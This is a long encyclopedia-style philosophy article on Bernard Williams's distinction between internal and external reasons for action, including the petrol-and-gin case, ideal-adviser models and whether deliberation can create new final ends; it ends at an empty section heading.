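# Internal reasons and whether sound deliberation can generate new final ends

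## What internal reasons, external reasons and final ends are

In the philosophy of action, an internal reason is one that a person has only if sound reasoning could lead them from what already motivates them to the action. An external reason, if any exist, is one that a person has whether or not such reasoning could lead them to act. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the two terms in 1979 and argued that all reasons for action are internal. Philosophers who agree with him are called internalists, and those who think some reasons are external are called externalists. The dispute matters for ethics because, if every reason is internal, a man who cares about nothing that kindness would serve may have no reason to be kind. Anyone who told him he had one would then be mistaken, though other criticisms of him might be fair.

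People acquire new ends throughout their lives. Someone who ignored birds at thirty may get up before dawn to watch them at fifty. That person may have reasoned their way to the new end or acquired it without reasoning. The difference matters to internalists because they hold that people have exactly those reasons that their own reasoning could lead them to. The more reasoning can add to what moves people, the more reasons they may have without yet knowing it.

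Philosophers usually trace the debate to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and use "Humean" for the view that reasoning yields a new desire only from a desire already present. *Reasons for Action* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that scholars disagree about whether Hume himself held the theories of reasons and motivation now named after him. Williams opened the modern discussion with *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He returned to it in a 1989 paper, a 1995 reply to a critic, and a 2001 postscript, which Elijah Millgram printed with the original paper in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*.

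### Reasons that favour an action and reasons that explain it

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person took to count in favour of an action and acted on. The two often coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for the tax and the government's motivating reason. But if the government acts because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, then reducing child obesity is not its motivating reason, though it may still be a normative reason for the tax.

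Some reasons explain an action without favouring it or being something the agent counts in its favour. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves him to kill her, but anyone who knows the facts would explain the killing by his belief that she was unfaithful.

Normative reasons can also conflict. You may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny, and a reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone in the room. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* if it counts for something but a stronger reason can outweigh it. When Williams says that someone has a reason, he means only a pro tanto reason. In *Internal and external reasons*, he remarks that a person can have reason to do many things that they have other, stronger reasons not to do.

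Internalism is a thesis about normative reasons. If it were about motivating reasons, it would be the near-truism that people act intentionally only on what moves them. Williams connects the two kinds of reason. He thinks that something can be a reason for a person only if that person could act on it, and that if they did, it would help explain the action. His argument against external reasons starts from this connection.

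### Two readings of one sentence

Williams distinguishes two readings of sentences of the form "A has a reason to do X". On the internal reading, the sentence implies, roughly, that A has some motive which doing X would serve, so it is false if A has no such motive. On the external reading, the sentence can be true even if A has no such motive.

His example comes from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family urges him to join the army because family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead elsewhere. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to join. If they meant this internally, they would have to take it back on learning that no reasoning from what Owen cares about would lead him to enlist. They would not take it back, so they mean it externally.

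Anomaly (2008), in *Internal Reasons and the Ought-Implies-Can Principle*, imagines that Owen may be a committed pacifist, or may be deeply averse to the conformity of army life. He then considers a different Owen, who could come to respond to honour and tradition while remaining more or less the same person. This second Owen arguably does have a reason to join, but it is an internal one, because it depends on a disposition he already had and that reasoning would only activate. The family's claim is external in the interesting sense only if Owen has no such disposition for reasoning to work on.

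His family might also persuade him. With enough moving rhetoric, they could get him to want to enlist and to believe he has a reason to, and from then on an internal reason claim about him could be true. This would be a conversion, a change in what moves someone that is not the conclusion of reasoning from what moved them before. Conversion is not enough for externalists, who want to say that Owen had the reason before anyone persuaded him and that he would be getting something right in coming to see it.

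The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* cites Owen's case to show that external reason claims need not be moral ones, since family honour is hardly a demand of morality. Many philosophers nonetheless come to the subject through an interest in morality. Lord and Plunkett's *Reasons internalism* (2017) mentions the thought that anyone has a reason to help a person in need when helping is easy, which seems to hold whatever the helper wants. It also describes a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder that points the other way. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley hates it, and both are invited to a party with dancing. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is the difference in what they want. So at least some reasons seem to depend on a person's psychology, and philosophers disagree about whether all of them do.

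### The motivational set

Williams uses the letter S for a person's motivational set, which is everything that can move that person to act. He often describes its contents as desires, using "desire" as a formal term for anything in S. His list in *Internal and external reasons* includes dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects that embody a person's commitments. He may have emphasized desire partly because of the paper he was answering. According to *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024), Williams wrote the original paper as a response to one by Martin Hollis on the relation of desire to reason.

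Williams says that the desires and projects in a person's S need not be egoistic, and that non-egoistic ones provide internal reasons equally well. A daughter's concern for her father belongs to her S, and a juror's attachment to fairness belongs to the juror's. Queloz adds that projects need not be self-centred either, in the way a Romantic artist's project is if he himself must create the work. For example, a person can want a cathedral finished without minding who finishes it.

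Internalism also does not require people to think about their own S when they deliberate. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration thinks about human beings, and would misunderstand her own belief if she supposed that it held only because she cared. On Queloz's reading, her motivation shows in her finding the thought compelling and need not be a premise in it. He compares this motivation to the eyes, which a person needs in order to see but which do not appear in the visual field.

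A person can need something but have no interest in getting it. Williams accepts that this indifference can persist after deliberation without resting on any false belief. If so, the need alone gives that person no internal reason to get it.

Williams (1995) states the internalist condition more exactly in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, the reprint of the 1989 paper. He holds that A has a reason to do X only if A could reach the conclusion to do X by a "sound deliberative route" from S, the motivations A already has. Such a route is reasoning that starts from S, is free of relevant error and ignorance, and ends with A being moved to act. In the 2001 version of the condition, the route runs from S to A's actually doing X. *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter of a book on Williams, treats this version as his preferred one.

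The words "only if" make a route necessary for having a reason, but leave open whether it is sufficient. Some externalists object that a person has no reason to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass, even if that is what the person most wants to do. This objection applies only to the view that wanting to do something is enough to give one a reason to do it. Williams did not argue for that view, though he believed something like it. Anomaly quotes an aside in the 1989 paper where Williams says the condition is probably sufficient too, before setting the issue aside, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar remark in a 1985 book. Anomaly also accuses Williams of a careless slip in 1979, where one formula makes having a suitable desire both necessary and sufficient for having a reason. This is a little harsh, because Williams offers the formula as the simplest possible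 model and immediately calls it too simple.

### Kinds of end, and what would make one new

An end, as the term is used here, is something a person pursues, whether or not they ought to. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz distinguishes kinds of ends using the example of a man who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. If he wants to run just for the sake of running, the run is a final end. If he wants to run because he wants to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, a means to something further. If he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive end. It is not quite a means to exercise, because running two miles *is* getting exercise. He could ride his stationary bicycle instead, and might choose between the two by asking which is easier on his knees or whether the noise will bother the neighbours.

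The same run can be both a final end and a means, since a person may love running and also do it for their health. Schmidtz observes that if a person pursues one thing purely as a means to another and then gives up the other, the means becomes pointless. A final end does not depend on another end in this way.

This suggests how to tell whether someone has acquired a new final end, as opposed to a new means or a new way of putting an old end. Take a woman who starts running because her doctor has frightened her about her heart, and who is still running two years later. Her running has become a new final end if it passes three tests:

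- It was not in her S before. If she loved running as a girl and had let it lapse, the doctor revived an old end.
- It would survive the loss of the end from which she reached it. Suppose she learns that running does nothing for her heart. If she then stops, running was only ever a means.
- It ranks her options in a way that no earlier end of hers did. As far as her heart is concerned, an hour on a treadmill and an hour over the hills may come out level. If she now cares which it is, and the preference does not come from an old love of scenery, then something new is at work.

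This test is provisional, and some philosophers would dispute it. Because S contains dispositions as well as conscious wants, a determined Humean can always reply that the woman was disposed to love running all along and that exercise only revealed this. If that reply is right, almost no end would pass the first part of the test. The second part can mislead, since an end may persist without its original support only because it has gained another, such as the friends she now runs with. The second part will also seem too strict to anyone who thinks that specification, the reasoning that turns a vague end into a more definite one, produces new ends, because the definite end may still depend on the vague one. The test is still useful, if only because anyone who applies it to claim that an end is new must say in what respect.

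### Three questions that are easily confused

Williams thinks deliberation can at least change a person's ends. In *Internal and external reasons* he warns against treating S as fixed, and says that imagination can create new desires as well as remove old ones. In one of his examples, a person who wants entertainment works out what would make for an entertaining evening. That gives the person something new to pursue, but it is a constitutive end, and it would lapse if the person no longer wanted to be entertained. His remarks on imagination do not settle whether deliberation can produce a final end that passes all three parts of the test.

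Williams agrees with Hume that deliberation needs an existing motive to start from. On his view, what it is rational for a person to do always depends at least partly on that person's existing motivations. One can accept this and still think that deliberation adds ends, since reasoning that begins from an old end may lead to a new one. The traditional question of whether reason can "give rise to a motivation" obscures this distinction. Williams calls the question unclear, because rational processes obviously do give rise to new motivations. He doubts that they could do so without an earlier motivation to work from.

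*Can a person have a reason that deliberation would never reach?* This question is about what reasons there are, and a theory of what reasoning can do does not answer it alone. Owen's family could accept everything Hume said about motivation, agree that Owen will never reason his way into the army, and still insist that he has a reason to enlist. A critic could say the same of an imaginary machine that values only paperclips. Conversely, a view can give deliberation more power than Hume did and still be internalist. Kant held that anyone who deliberated correctly would recognise the demands of morality, whatever their S contained. Williams, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, counts this as a limiting case of internalism, though many readers would take it for externalism. He does so because, on Kant's view, there is always a route to those demands from where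 the person already stands.

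## How to test whether an agent has an internal reason

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams starts with what he calls the sub-Humean model, on which a person has a reason to do whatever would serve one of their desires. He then revises it into a version he accepts. He never wrote his revisions out as a procedure, but put in order they give five steps for finding out whether a person, A, has an internal reason to do some action, X.

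1. List what moves A.
2. Strike out any desire that depends on a false belief.
3. Supply the relevant facts that A does not know.
4. Look for a sound deliberative route from what remains to doing X.
5. Treat a route, if there is one, as showing only that A has a reason to do X, which other reasons may outweigh.

If there is no route, A has no internal reason to do X. Each of the first four steps requires a choice on which internalists disagree.

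### The gin and the petrol

Williams's best-known case is a man who wants a gin and tonic. He believes the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

His motivational set (S) contains a desire for a gin and tonic, a desire to drink what is in this bottle and, presumably, a wish not to be poisoned, which he is not thinking about now. So the list at step one has to include things that A does not have in mind. Williams allows that it can even include things A does not know about, but an unknown desire gives A a reason to do X only if doing X could answer a practical question that arises partly from that desire. Suppose a woman washes her hands thirty times a day because of guilt she has never admitted to herself. Her guilt explains the washing but gives her no reason to wash, because washing only symbolises getting rid of guilt.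 But a student abroad who is homesick without realising it does have a reason to go home for a week, because going would satisfy his desire.

People are often wrong about what they want, which is a good reason to count desires like the student's. But a critic who dislikes the test's result can always credit A with a hidden desire that reverses it. Williams's restriction rules out merely symbolic connections but doesn't prevent this, so the critic needs independent evidence of the desire, such as the student's low spirits whenever someone mentions his town.

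Step two removes the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle, since he has it only because he falsely believes the bottle contains gin. His desire for a gin and tonic does not depend on that mistake, so it stays. But it gives him no reason to drink what is in the bottle, because doing so would not satisfy that desire. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has one.

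Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink, though he takes the case for saying so seriously. If the man does drink, his desire and belief explain the action, and the explanation would have the same form if the bottle had held gin. But if that were enough for an internal reason, Williams argues, the notion would concern only the explanation of action and not rationality, and philosophers would look for another kind of reason that did concern rationality. He still grants that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief.

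Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016) offers a rule for deciding which desires to strike out. Some desires rest on others through reasoning, as a desire to take the number 5 bus rests on a desire to go to the beach. Tubert calls these motivated desires, and she strikes them out if the reasoning behind them is bad or the desire they rest on has gone. An unmotivated desire, such as a strong wish to be at the beach that someone wakes up with, rests on no other desire, so she keeps it. The rule gives the right result in the petrol case, but it seems narrower than Williams's. Suppose a man falls in love with a stranger while falsely believing that she wrote his favourite book. He did not reason his way to this love from another desire, so Tubert's rule seems to keep it, whereas Williams would strike it out if it depended on the false belief.

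Step three is to tell the man that the stuff is petrol. Here his ignorance of the fact and his false belief are the same error, but a person can also lack a fact without believing anything false. Suppose there is a bottle of real gin in the cupboard behind him, and he has never wondered what is in there. He seems to have a reason to open the cupboard without knowing it. Now suppose instead that strangers are giving away gin at a party across town. Williams thinks an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if it bears on what they do in a fairly "close and immediate" way. Otherwise, we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew. He does not say where the line falls, but he thinks it must be connected to when a person's ignorance helps to explain what they actually do.

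A more generous test, which also counts facts the person had no way of suspecting at the time, has some merit. People say "I had a reason to do it all along" about such facts. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, takes this to show that claims about a person's reasons, unlike claims about how rational the person was, need not fit what the person could have known. But on this test everyone has a vast number of reasons nobody could guess, such as a reason to dig wherever there happens to be buried treasure. That may be tolerable so long as nobody criticises people for ignoring them. Someone giving advice or making a criticism will usually want Williams's stricter test.

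At step four, there is no route from wanting gin to drinking petrol, but there are routes to other actions, such as going to the shop to buy gin. For Williams, practical reasoning starts when the man asks which way of getting gin would be cheapest or most convenient, or whether he can go to the shop and be home before his guests arrive. Merely discovering that something is a means to an end does not count. Practical reasoning also includes deciding which of two conflicting ends matters more to him, and working out what would count as achieving an end.

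So far we have found only that he has no reason to drink the petrol. To show that he has a reason *not* to drink it, we need a separate deliberative route, and his wish not to be poisoned provides one.

Step five matters for the trip to the shop. He has a reason to go, but if he has promised to be at home when his sister calls, he may have a better reason to stay in.

### The patient who denies caring about his health

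In Williams's other, harder case, a man needs medicine but "consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health". People will still tell him that he has a reason to take it, and the question is whether they can mean this in the internal sense.

Williams thinks people can often speak in the internal sense when they say that a sick man has a reason to take his medicine, even if he shows no interest in his health. They may think that at some level he must want to be well, which is a claim about what belongs on the list at step one. If he does have that wish, it passes Williams's restriction on unknown desires, since taking the medicine is a straightforward way to satisfy it. If he doesn't, the later steps may still show that he has a reason. His indifference may rest on a false belief, perhaps that the illness is trivial. He may not know what the next stage of the illness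 is like. Or he may care nothing for health itself but a great deal about finishing the boat he is building, which he can't do from a hospital bed. Any of these could give him a reason, though he might also have a stronger reason to refuse if the drug clouded his mind.

To show that the man has no internal reason to take the medicine, one has to assume that none of this is so. Williams accepts that the man would then have no such reason, but stresses "how strong these assumptions are", and how seldom we are likely to think we know them to be true. Someone who grants all of them and still insists that the man has a reason is speaking in the external sense.

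One sound route from S to the action is therefore enough to show that someone could reach it by deliberating, but showing that he couldn't requires checking everything in S and every way of reasoning from it. This makes internalism less harsh in practice than it sounds. A doctor who tells a reluctant patient that he has a reason to take his pills is usually making a sensible guess about what the patient cares about. It also makes internalism hard to refute with real people, which is why its critics tend to invent characters and stipulate their motivations.

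### Example or advice

Steps two and three replace the actual person, A, with a corrected one, whom philosophers often call A+. There are then two ways to carry out step four. On the *example model* (also called the "exemplar" model), A has a reason to do whatever A+ would be moved to do. On the *advice model*, A has a reason to do whatever A+ would want A to do. Sobel and Sinclair (2017, *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*) both read Williams as holding the example model. Both models count against drinking the petrol in the gin case, but their results sometimes differ.

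Michael Smith, who favours the advice model, illustrates the difference with a case he adapts from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would feel no such urge and would go over to shake the winner's hand. On the example model, then, the actual player has a reason to go over too. But if she went over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent.

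Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name from Shope (1978). It is the mistake of explaining a fact about a person by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would change that fact. The player has a reason to keep away *because* she is not fully rational. Her rational counterpart is in no danger of hitting anyone, so the counterpart has no such reason and is not moved to keep away. The example model therefore misses the actual player's reason.

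The same thing can happen to the man with the petrol. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, considers a version in which he has a reason to find out what is in his glass. Once he learns this in step three, he has no motive to inquire, so a thorough correction destroys a reason that the test was supposed to detect. Williams raised this kind of problem for John McDowell's appeal to what a fully virtuous person would be moved to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he objected that people who fall short of full virtue have reasons that a fully virtuous person would not have.

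The advice model gives the right answer in the squash case. The player's rational counterpart, knowing how angry she is, would want her to leave the court and calm down. The man's counterpart, knowing that the glass holds petrol, could want him to sniff it before he drinks. The advice model is therefore better at handling reasons that people have only because they are irrational or uninformed.

The advice model brings new difficulties. The adviser has to treat part of A's psychology as fixed, such as the player's inability to control herself, without also deferring to the man's desire to drink from this glass. Tubert tries to settle this by distinguishing motivated from unmotivated desires. On her version of the model, the adviser takes as given what A is capable of doing and any desires A has that are not for the sake of something else, and can correct everything else.

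Another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Matthew Bedke, is explaining why A+ would care what A does. A+ is supposed to have A's desires after correction, and most people have no desires about how a less rational version of themselves should behave. Giving A+ a concern for A's welfare would solve this, but it would make A's reasons depend partly on a desire that A never had. Bedke's alternative, as Sinclair describes it, is to ask what A+ would want for herself if she were in A's actual circumstances.

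Kate Manne proposes a different repair to internalism, on which A has a reason to do X only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do X after an ideal adviser had reasoned with A about what to do. To preserve the man's reason to inquire, she ends the conversation early. The adviser tells him that the stuff is not what he thinks and asks whether he would like to know what it is, which motivates him to find out. Hyun thinks this works for the petrol case but not in general. He imagines an extreme introvert who has become lonely and would love to see an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her so much that she wants no more company for weeks. She has an excellent reason to call her friend, yet even a few words with the adviser would remove her wish to do so. The case is a problem for Manne's view because that view requires the introvert herself to talk to the adviser and then be moved,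 whereas Smith's advice model doesn't require anyone to talk to her.

### What the word "sound" brings in

Step four requires a *sound* route, and internalists disagree about what makes a route sound. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, compares three standards. Gilbert Harman requires reasoning that makes A's beliefs and desires as coherent as possible. Williams requires relevant knowledge and a vivid enough imagination, but not coherence. Smith requires knowledge and coherence, but not imagination. In *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, Smith points out that Williams's standard gives imagination a role separate from that of knowledge. The same person could reach a motive by Smith's route but not by Williams's. Lillehammer argues that internalists cannot say which standard is correct, and why, without giving up internalism.

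Suppose the standard for sound reasoning depends on what A already wants. If sound reasoning is whatever reasoning A wants to engage in, A may want to follow a principle that nobody could follow. For example, nobody could act only on false beliefs, because that would require true beliefs about which of one's beliefs were false. If sound reasoning is instead whatever reasoning promotes A's desires, Lillehammer thinks internalists are back to the sub-Humean model they were trying to improve on. This definition would also count botched reasoning as sound whenever it happened to get A what A wanted. Defining sound reasoning by what A would want after reasoning soundly is circular.

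Suppose instead that the standard does not depend on what A wants. Then A is rationally required to deliberate in some ways and not others, whatever A's desires. But deliberating is an action, so a reason to deliberate in a certain way is a reason for action. If A has that reason whatever A wants, it is an external reason.

An internalist might reply by counting only the routes that A can actually follow. Lillehammer responds with the example of a man who cannot imagine how his behaviour affects other people. If he could imagine it, he would want to behave differently, and so he may well have a reason to. But he cannot reach that desire by reasoning, and only something like therapy would change him. To find his reason, internalists have to ask what he would want if he could deliberate well, and Lillehammer says that this relies on a standard of good deliberation that does not depend on the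 man's desires. Lillehammer also rejects the reply that the standard governs only belief. Weighing evidence is also an activity, and on the internalist view someone might have no reason to engage in it. Lillehammer thinks such a person would plausibly have no reason to reason in one way rather than another.

The most promising reply is that a standard for reasoning is not itself a reason to reason. A sum is wrong whether or not the person adding it up has any reason to get it right. Internalists can likewise say that deliberation is sound or unsound whatever A wants, and that A's reasons are the ones that sound deliberation from S would reach. Whether A has a reason to deliberate is a further question, which they can answer by running the test again with "deliberate" in place of X. Sobel recommends something similar, though he does not mention Lillehammer. He thinks A's reasons depend on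 A's motivations, but that the standard for the deliberation that reveals those reasons does not depend on them.

Williams tried to find the standard inside S. In the 1989 paper, which Sobel quotes, he says that any rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually and rationally correctly informed". Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this, although he demands one from anybody who says that every rational deliberator is committed to morality. Sobel adds that even if everyone wanted to be well informed, and so had a reason to become so, it would not follow that being well informed is part of deliberating soundly. Similarly, if all rational people wanted to look at great paintings, it would not follow that sound deliberation must take place in front of them. Sobel prefers Connie Rosati's proposal, in which A's own concerns about which forms of deliberation have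 authority determine how to correct A, but he ultimately thinks internalists do better to keep the standard separate from the desires.

Keeping them apart answers Lillehammer's charge of inconsistency, but if the standard of soundness does not come from A's desires and includes getting the facts right, internalists must explain why it does not also include prudence or concern for others. Sobel says he believes there is a principled answer but declines to give it in that paper. Without one, an externalist can build morality into the standard and claim that everyone has a route to it.

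### Whether a reason must be able to explain what someone does

Williams's main argument for internalism relies on his requirement that people be able to act for the reasons they have, which Sobel calls the explanation condition. Sobel is a subjectivist, meaning he thinks A's reasons are reasons *because of* what is in A's motivational set. He nevertheless argues that subjectivists should drop the condition.

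He begins by asking what "able" means. If it means only that A does X in some possible situation, the condition rules out almost nothing. If it means that the consideration moves A to do X in some possible situation, the condition is still too weak, because brain surgery could make someone care about counting blades of grass. Williams needs it to mean that the consideration moves A after sound deliberation from A's actual S. But that is internalism itself, so an externalist has no reason to grant it.

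Sobel then relies on the advice model to argue that the condition is false. His example is a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want to try again. Someone who knows the taste would advise a friend who doesn't to try it, so the friend has a reason to. But the friend cannot yet be moved by what it tastes like, and anyone who knows the taste has no wish to repeat it. Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if A has it and the fully informed A+ does not. He calls it *superfragile* if nobody could have the reason and be moved by it at the same time, and he thinks the taste may be an example. By Williams's definition these are external reasons, since no sound deliberation would end with A being moved by them. Yet they depend on what A would enjoy or be glad of, which is the kind of thing subjectivists think reasons depend on.

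Sobel separates two claims that Williams's readers often conflate. Internalism, as Williams defines it, is the claim that reasons and possible motivation always occur together. Subjectivism is a claim about what *makes* something a reason. Sobel illustrates the difference with Groundhog Day. In American folklore, six more weeks of winter follow if the groundhog returns to its hole on 2 February, but nobody thinks the groundhog causes the longer winter.

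Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, defends the requirement that people be able to act for their reasons against cases much like Sobel's. In one, from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves successful surprise parties and cannot stand unsuccessful ones, and a surprise party is waiting for him in the next room. This gives him a reason to go in, but telling him about the party would ruin the surprise and remove the reason. Robertson agrees that denying Nate has the reason would be implausible. He answers that a single reason usually consists of several facts, each of which can be described in more than one way. Nate can act for the reason if he can act under some description that picks out those facts in the right way.

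If that is right, Nate might go in because a friend tells him, truthfully, that there is something in the room he will love. The same reply would cover the peculiar taste, since a friend who has tried it can say "you'll be glad you did". But this may not save much of Williams's demand. He sets aside as secondary the cases where someone acts on a trusted person's word that there is a reason, without knowing what it is. In the basic case, a person acts on the particular consideration that is the reason, which Nate cannot do while the party is still a surprise.

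Tubert defends the link between reasons and action from within the advice model. She is answering Sobel, and also Smith and Philip Pettit, who think the model makes room for external reasons. On their account, if A cannot recognise and respond to the fact that A+ would want A to do something, A's reason to do it is external. Tubert points out that they arrived at the model through the example of the squash player, whose adviser tells her to leave because she cannot control herself. She argues that an adviser who considers A's limits in that case should do so in every case, and will then never give advice that A cannot follow. This is a good reply to Pettit and Smith. It is less clear that it answers the example of the peculiar taste, because A can try it but cannot be moved by the taste itself.

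Even if Sobel is right, his view does not help Owen Wingrave's family show that Owen has a reason to enlist. Owen's well-informed adviser would start from Owen's hatred of military life and would not advise him to enlist unless better information changed that hatred.

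## Whether all deliberation has to start from an existing motive

Williams's case against external reasons depends on his claim that deliberation can start only from something that already moves the person. The stronger Humean view is that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one, which suggests that it can extend a person's existing ends but can't produce new final ends. Many readers have taken Williams to rely on the Humean view, though he may not have needed it.

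### Williams's argument against external reasons

Williams does not number the steps of his argument in *Internal and external reasons*, but they run roughly as follows.

1. If something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. An external reason statement can be true of a person who has no motive to act on it. So its truth alone cannot explain anything that person does.
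3. If the person does act on it, the link between the reason and the action must be the person's belief in the statement.
4. A person who had no motive before, and who now believes the statement, has acquired a new motive.
5. Externalists need the person to acquire this motive by coming to believe the statement, and to come to believe it by deliberating correctly.
6. But the person has no earlier motive from which to deliberate to the new one. If there were such a motive, the reason would have been internal all along.

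Williams takes step 5 to show that an external reason statement must imply that the person would be moved to act if they deliberated correctly, whatever they cared about beforehand. Given step 6, he finds it very plausible that no such statement is true.

Sobel rejects the requirement in step 1, and Robertson defends it. Step 5 can look unfair because it requires a motive to come from reasoning only when the reason is external, while many internal reasons rest on desires that nobody reasoned their way to. *Are External Reasons Impossible?* (Cohon 1986) gives the example of someone who tries a new dish just to find out how it tastes. Cohon thinks Williams has a good answer. A person with an external reason is supposed to have it before having the motive, so something other than the motive must make it true that they have the reason. The only candidate Williams can find is that correct deliberation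 would produce the motive.

Cohon has more doubts about the move from step 2 to step 3. Williams supports it by saying that only something that motivates people to act can explain their intentional actions. This is obviously true if "motivates" means only that something in the person's mind caused the action. But the argument works only if it means that something in the person's motivational set (S) caused the action. Cohon thinks the claim is then probably false, and that it assumes what Williams is trying to prove. In one of her examples, a man who packs a lunch every evening packs one tonight, although he knows he is going to a restaurant tomorrow, because he does not connect the two. He packs it intentionally, and habit explains why, but packing it serves nothing he wants.

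The example is not decisive, because Williams lets S contain dispositions, and a habit is a disposition. Cohon anticipates this reply and points out that the more S can contain, the less Williams and his opponents have to disagree about. If S can contain beliefs, a philosopher who thinks beliefs alone can give people reasons will count as an internalist. She also accepts that cases of habit would not be enough for externalists, who need an action that correct deliberation would favour.

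Cohon's objection to step 6 is stronger. Williams says that practical reasoning is partly imaginative and that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He is content with this, since it means only that it is sometimes vague what reasons a person has. But he also wants to say that deliberation could never produce a motive without an earlier one to work from. Cohon replies that he cannot rule this out unless he can say which processes count as deliberation. This seems right, so Williams has not shown that external reasons are impossible, though it does not follow that there are any. As Cohon says, externalists still have to find a consideration that would move any well-informed person who was thinking rationally, and to say what mistake a person makes if it does not move them. She knew of nobody who had done so.

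Another reply to step 6 is that rational people have a general disposition to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. If so, anyone who came to believe an external reason statement would have something in S to act from. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what the person would be believing and how it could be true. If the belief is that correct deliberation would move them, a disposition to act on the belief does nothing to make it true. In a passage quoted in Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), the American philosopher R. Jay Wallace responds that externalists meant the disposition to explain how beliefs about reasons can lead people to act, not to settle what people have reason to do. That is a fair account of the disposition's purpose, but it doesn't answer Williams's question about how the belief could be true.

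### The standard reading and Finlay's

Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, says that the argument that a person's reasons depend on their desires is somewhat unclear and has convinced few of the philosophers who claim to understand it. On the standard reading, it rests on the Humean theory of motivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the claim that desires are necessary for motivation and beliefs are not sufficient for it. On this reading, a person has a reason only if it could motivate them, and it could motivate them only if they have a suitable desire. Therefore, they have a reason only if they have a suitable desire.

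The trouble is that "could" is ambiguous. It might mean that the person would be moved if they were fully rational. Most philosophers will accept that reasons could move people in this sense. But a person may be less than fully rational precisely because they lack some desire, such as a concern for their own future, so it doesn't follow that they must already have the desire. "Could" might instead mean that the person would be moved if they deliberated soundly from their actual desires. Then it does follow, but, as Sobel objected, the premise already assumes internalism.

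On this reading, the Humean theory of motivation is the weakest premise, and Finlay collects two objections to it. The first is that the theory makes a claim about causes. Hume himself thought we can learn what causes what only from experience, so nobody is entitled to assume in advance that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. The second is that even if people never act without a desire, they may not have had that desire before they deliberated, because deliberating may have produced it. The second objection is more damaging because someone can accept the theory's whole account of action and still deny that reasoning needs an earlier desire.

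One could drop the Humean theory and let S include any disposition to be moved. It would then be trivially true that what deliberation does to people depends on their S. Derek Parfit, whom Finlay quotes, observes that no externalist would mind conceding this. If reasoning leads someone to a decision, they must already have been someone whom reasoning might lead there. The argument then depends entirely on the premise to which Sobel objected.

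Finlay reads Williams differently, as starting from what the word "reason" means. In 1963 Donald Davidson had argued that the reasons that justify an action are a kind of explanation of it, in terms of the person's desires and beliefs. But if a man drinks petrol believing it to be gin, his action can be explained in this way even though he has no reason to drink, and people often have reasons that they fail to act on. On Finlay's reading, Williams thinks these cases are due to error and ignorance, and amends Davidson's view to allow for them. To say that a fact is a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why they *would* be moved to act if they deliberated soundly. If a man's glass really does contain gin, this is a reason for him to drink because it explains why he would be moved to drink after sound deliberation.

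An external reason would then have to explain why a person would be moved to act, independently of anything in that person's S. But nothing can explain what people do independently of what they are like, so there are no external reasons. Beliefs can still move people on this argument. Owen Wingrave might enlist because he comes to believe that his family's military tradition is a reason to do so. His belief would explain his enlisting, but the tradition itself would not, unless he were also disposed to be moved by the thought of it. Without that disposition, the tradition would not be a reason for him, and his belief would be false.

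This reading also helps explain why sound deliberation should correct people's mistakes but not their lack of prudence or concern for others, a question Sobel left open. Finlay suggests that Williams's answer is that we tell people about their reasons in order to influence them. Anyone deliberating can be expected to care about getting the facts right, but telling a woman indifferent to morality that she would do the right thing if she cared about it puts no pressure on her. The answer is ingenious, though externalists may say that a claim about someone's reasons can be true even if it doesn't move that person.

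The weakest premise in this reading is its starting definition. A reason may well be a kind of explanation without explaining anyone's *acting*. Finlay himself thinks that it may explain why to act, or why acting would be good in some respect. The fact that a bridge is about to collapse explains why it would be good to stay off it, even for someone whom nothing would motivate to stay off. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, similarly argues that nobody has given compelling support for the claim that reasons must be related in this way to what people care about. Finlay does not defend the definition. He claims only that Williams held it, and he admits that nothing Williams says about explanation settles the matter. But his reading fits the passages in which Williams rejects the simple Humean model and grants that a belief about reasons can motivate.

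The choice of reading affects how much reasoning can add to a person's ends. If Williams relies on the claim that every new desire comes from an old one, his argument against external reasons also counts against new final ends. On Finlay's reading, a disposition in S is enough. Someone could be disposed to be moved by the suffering of hens without ever having wanted hens to suffer less. If they then read about battery farms and gained that desire as a result, Williams could say both that they had an internal reason to help hens all along and that helping hens was a new end.

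### Desire-out, desire-in

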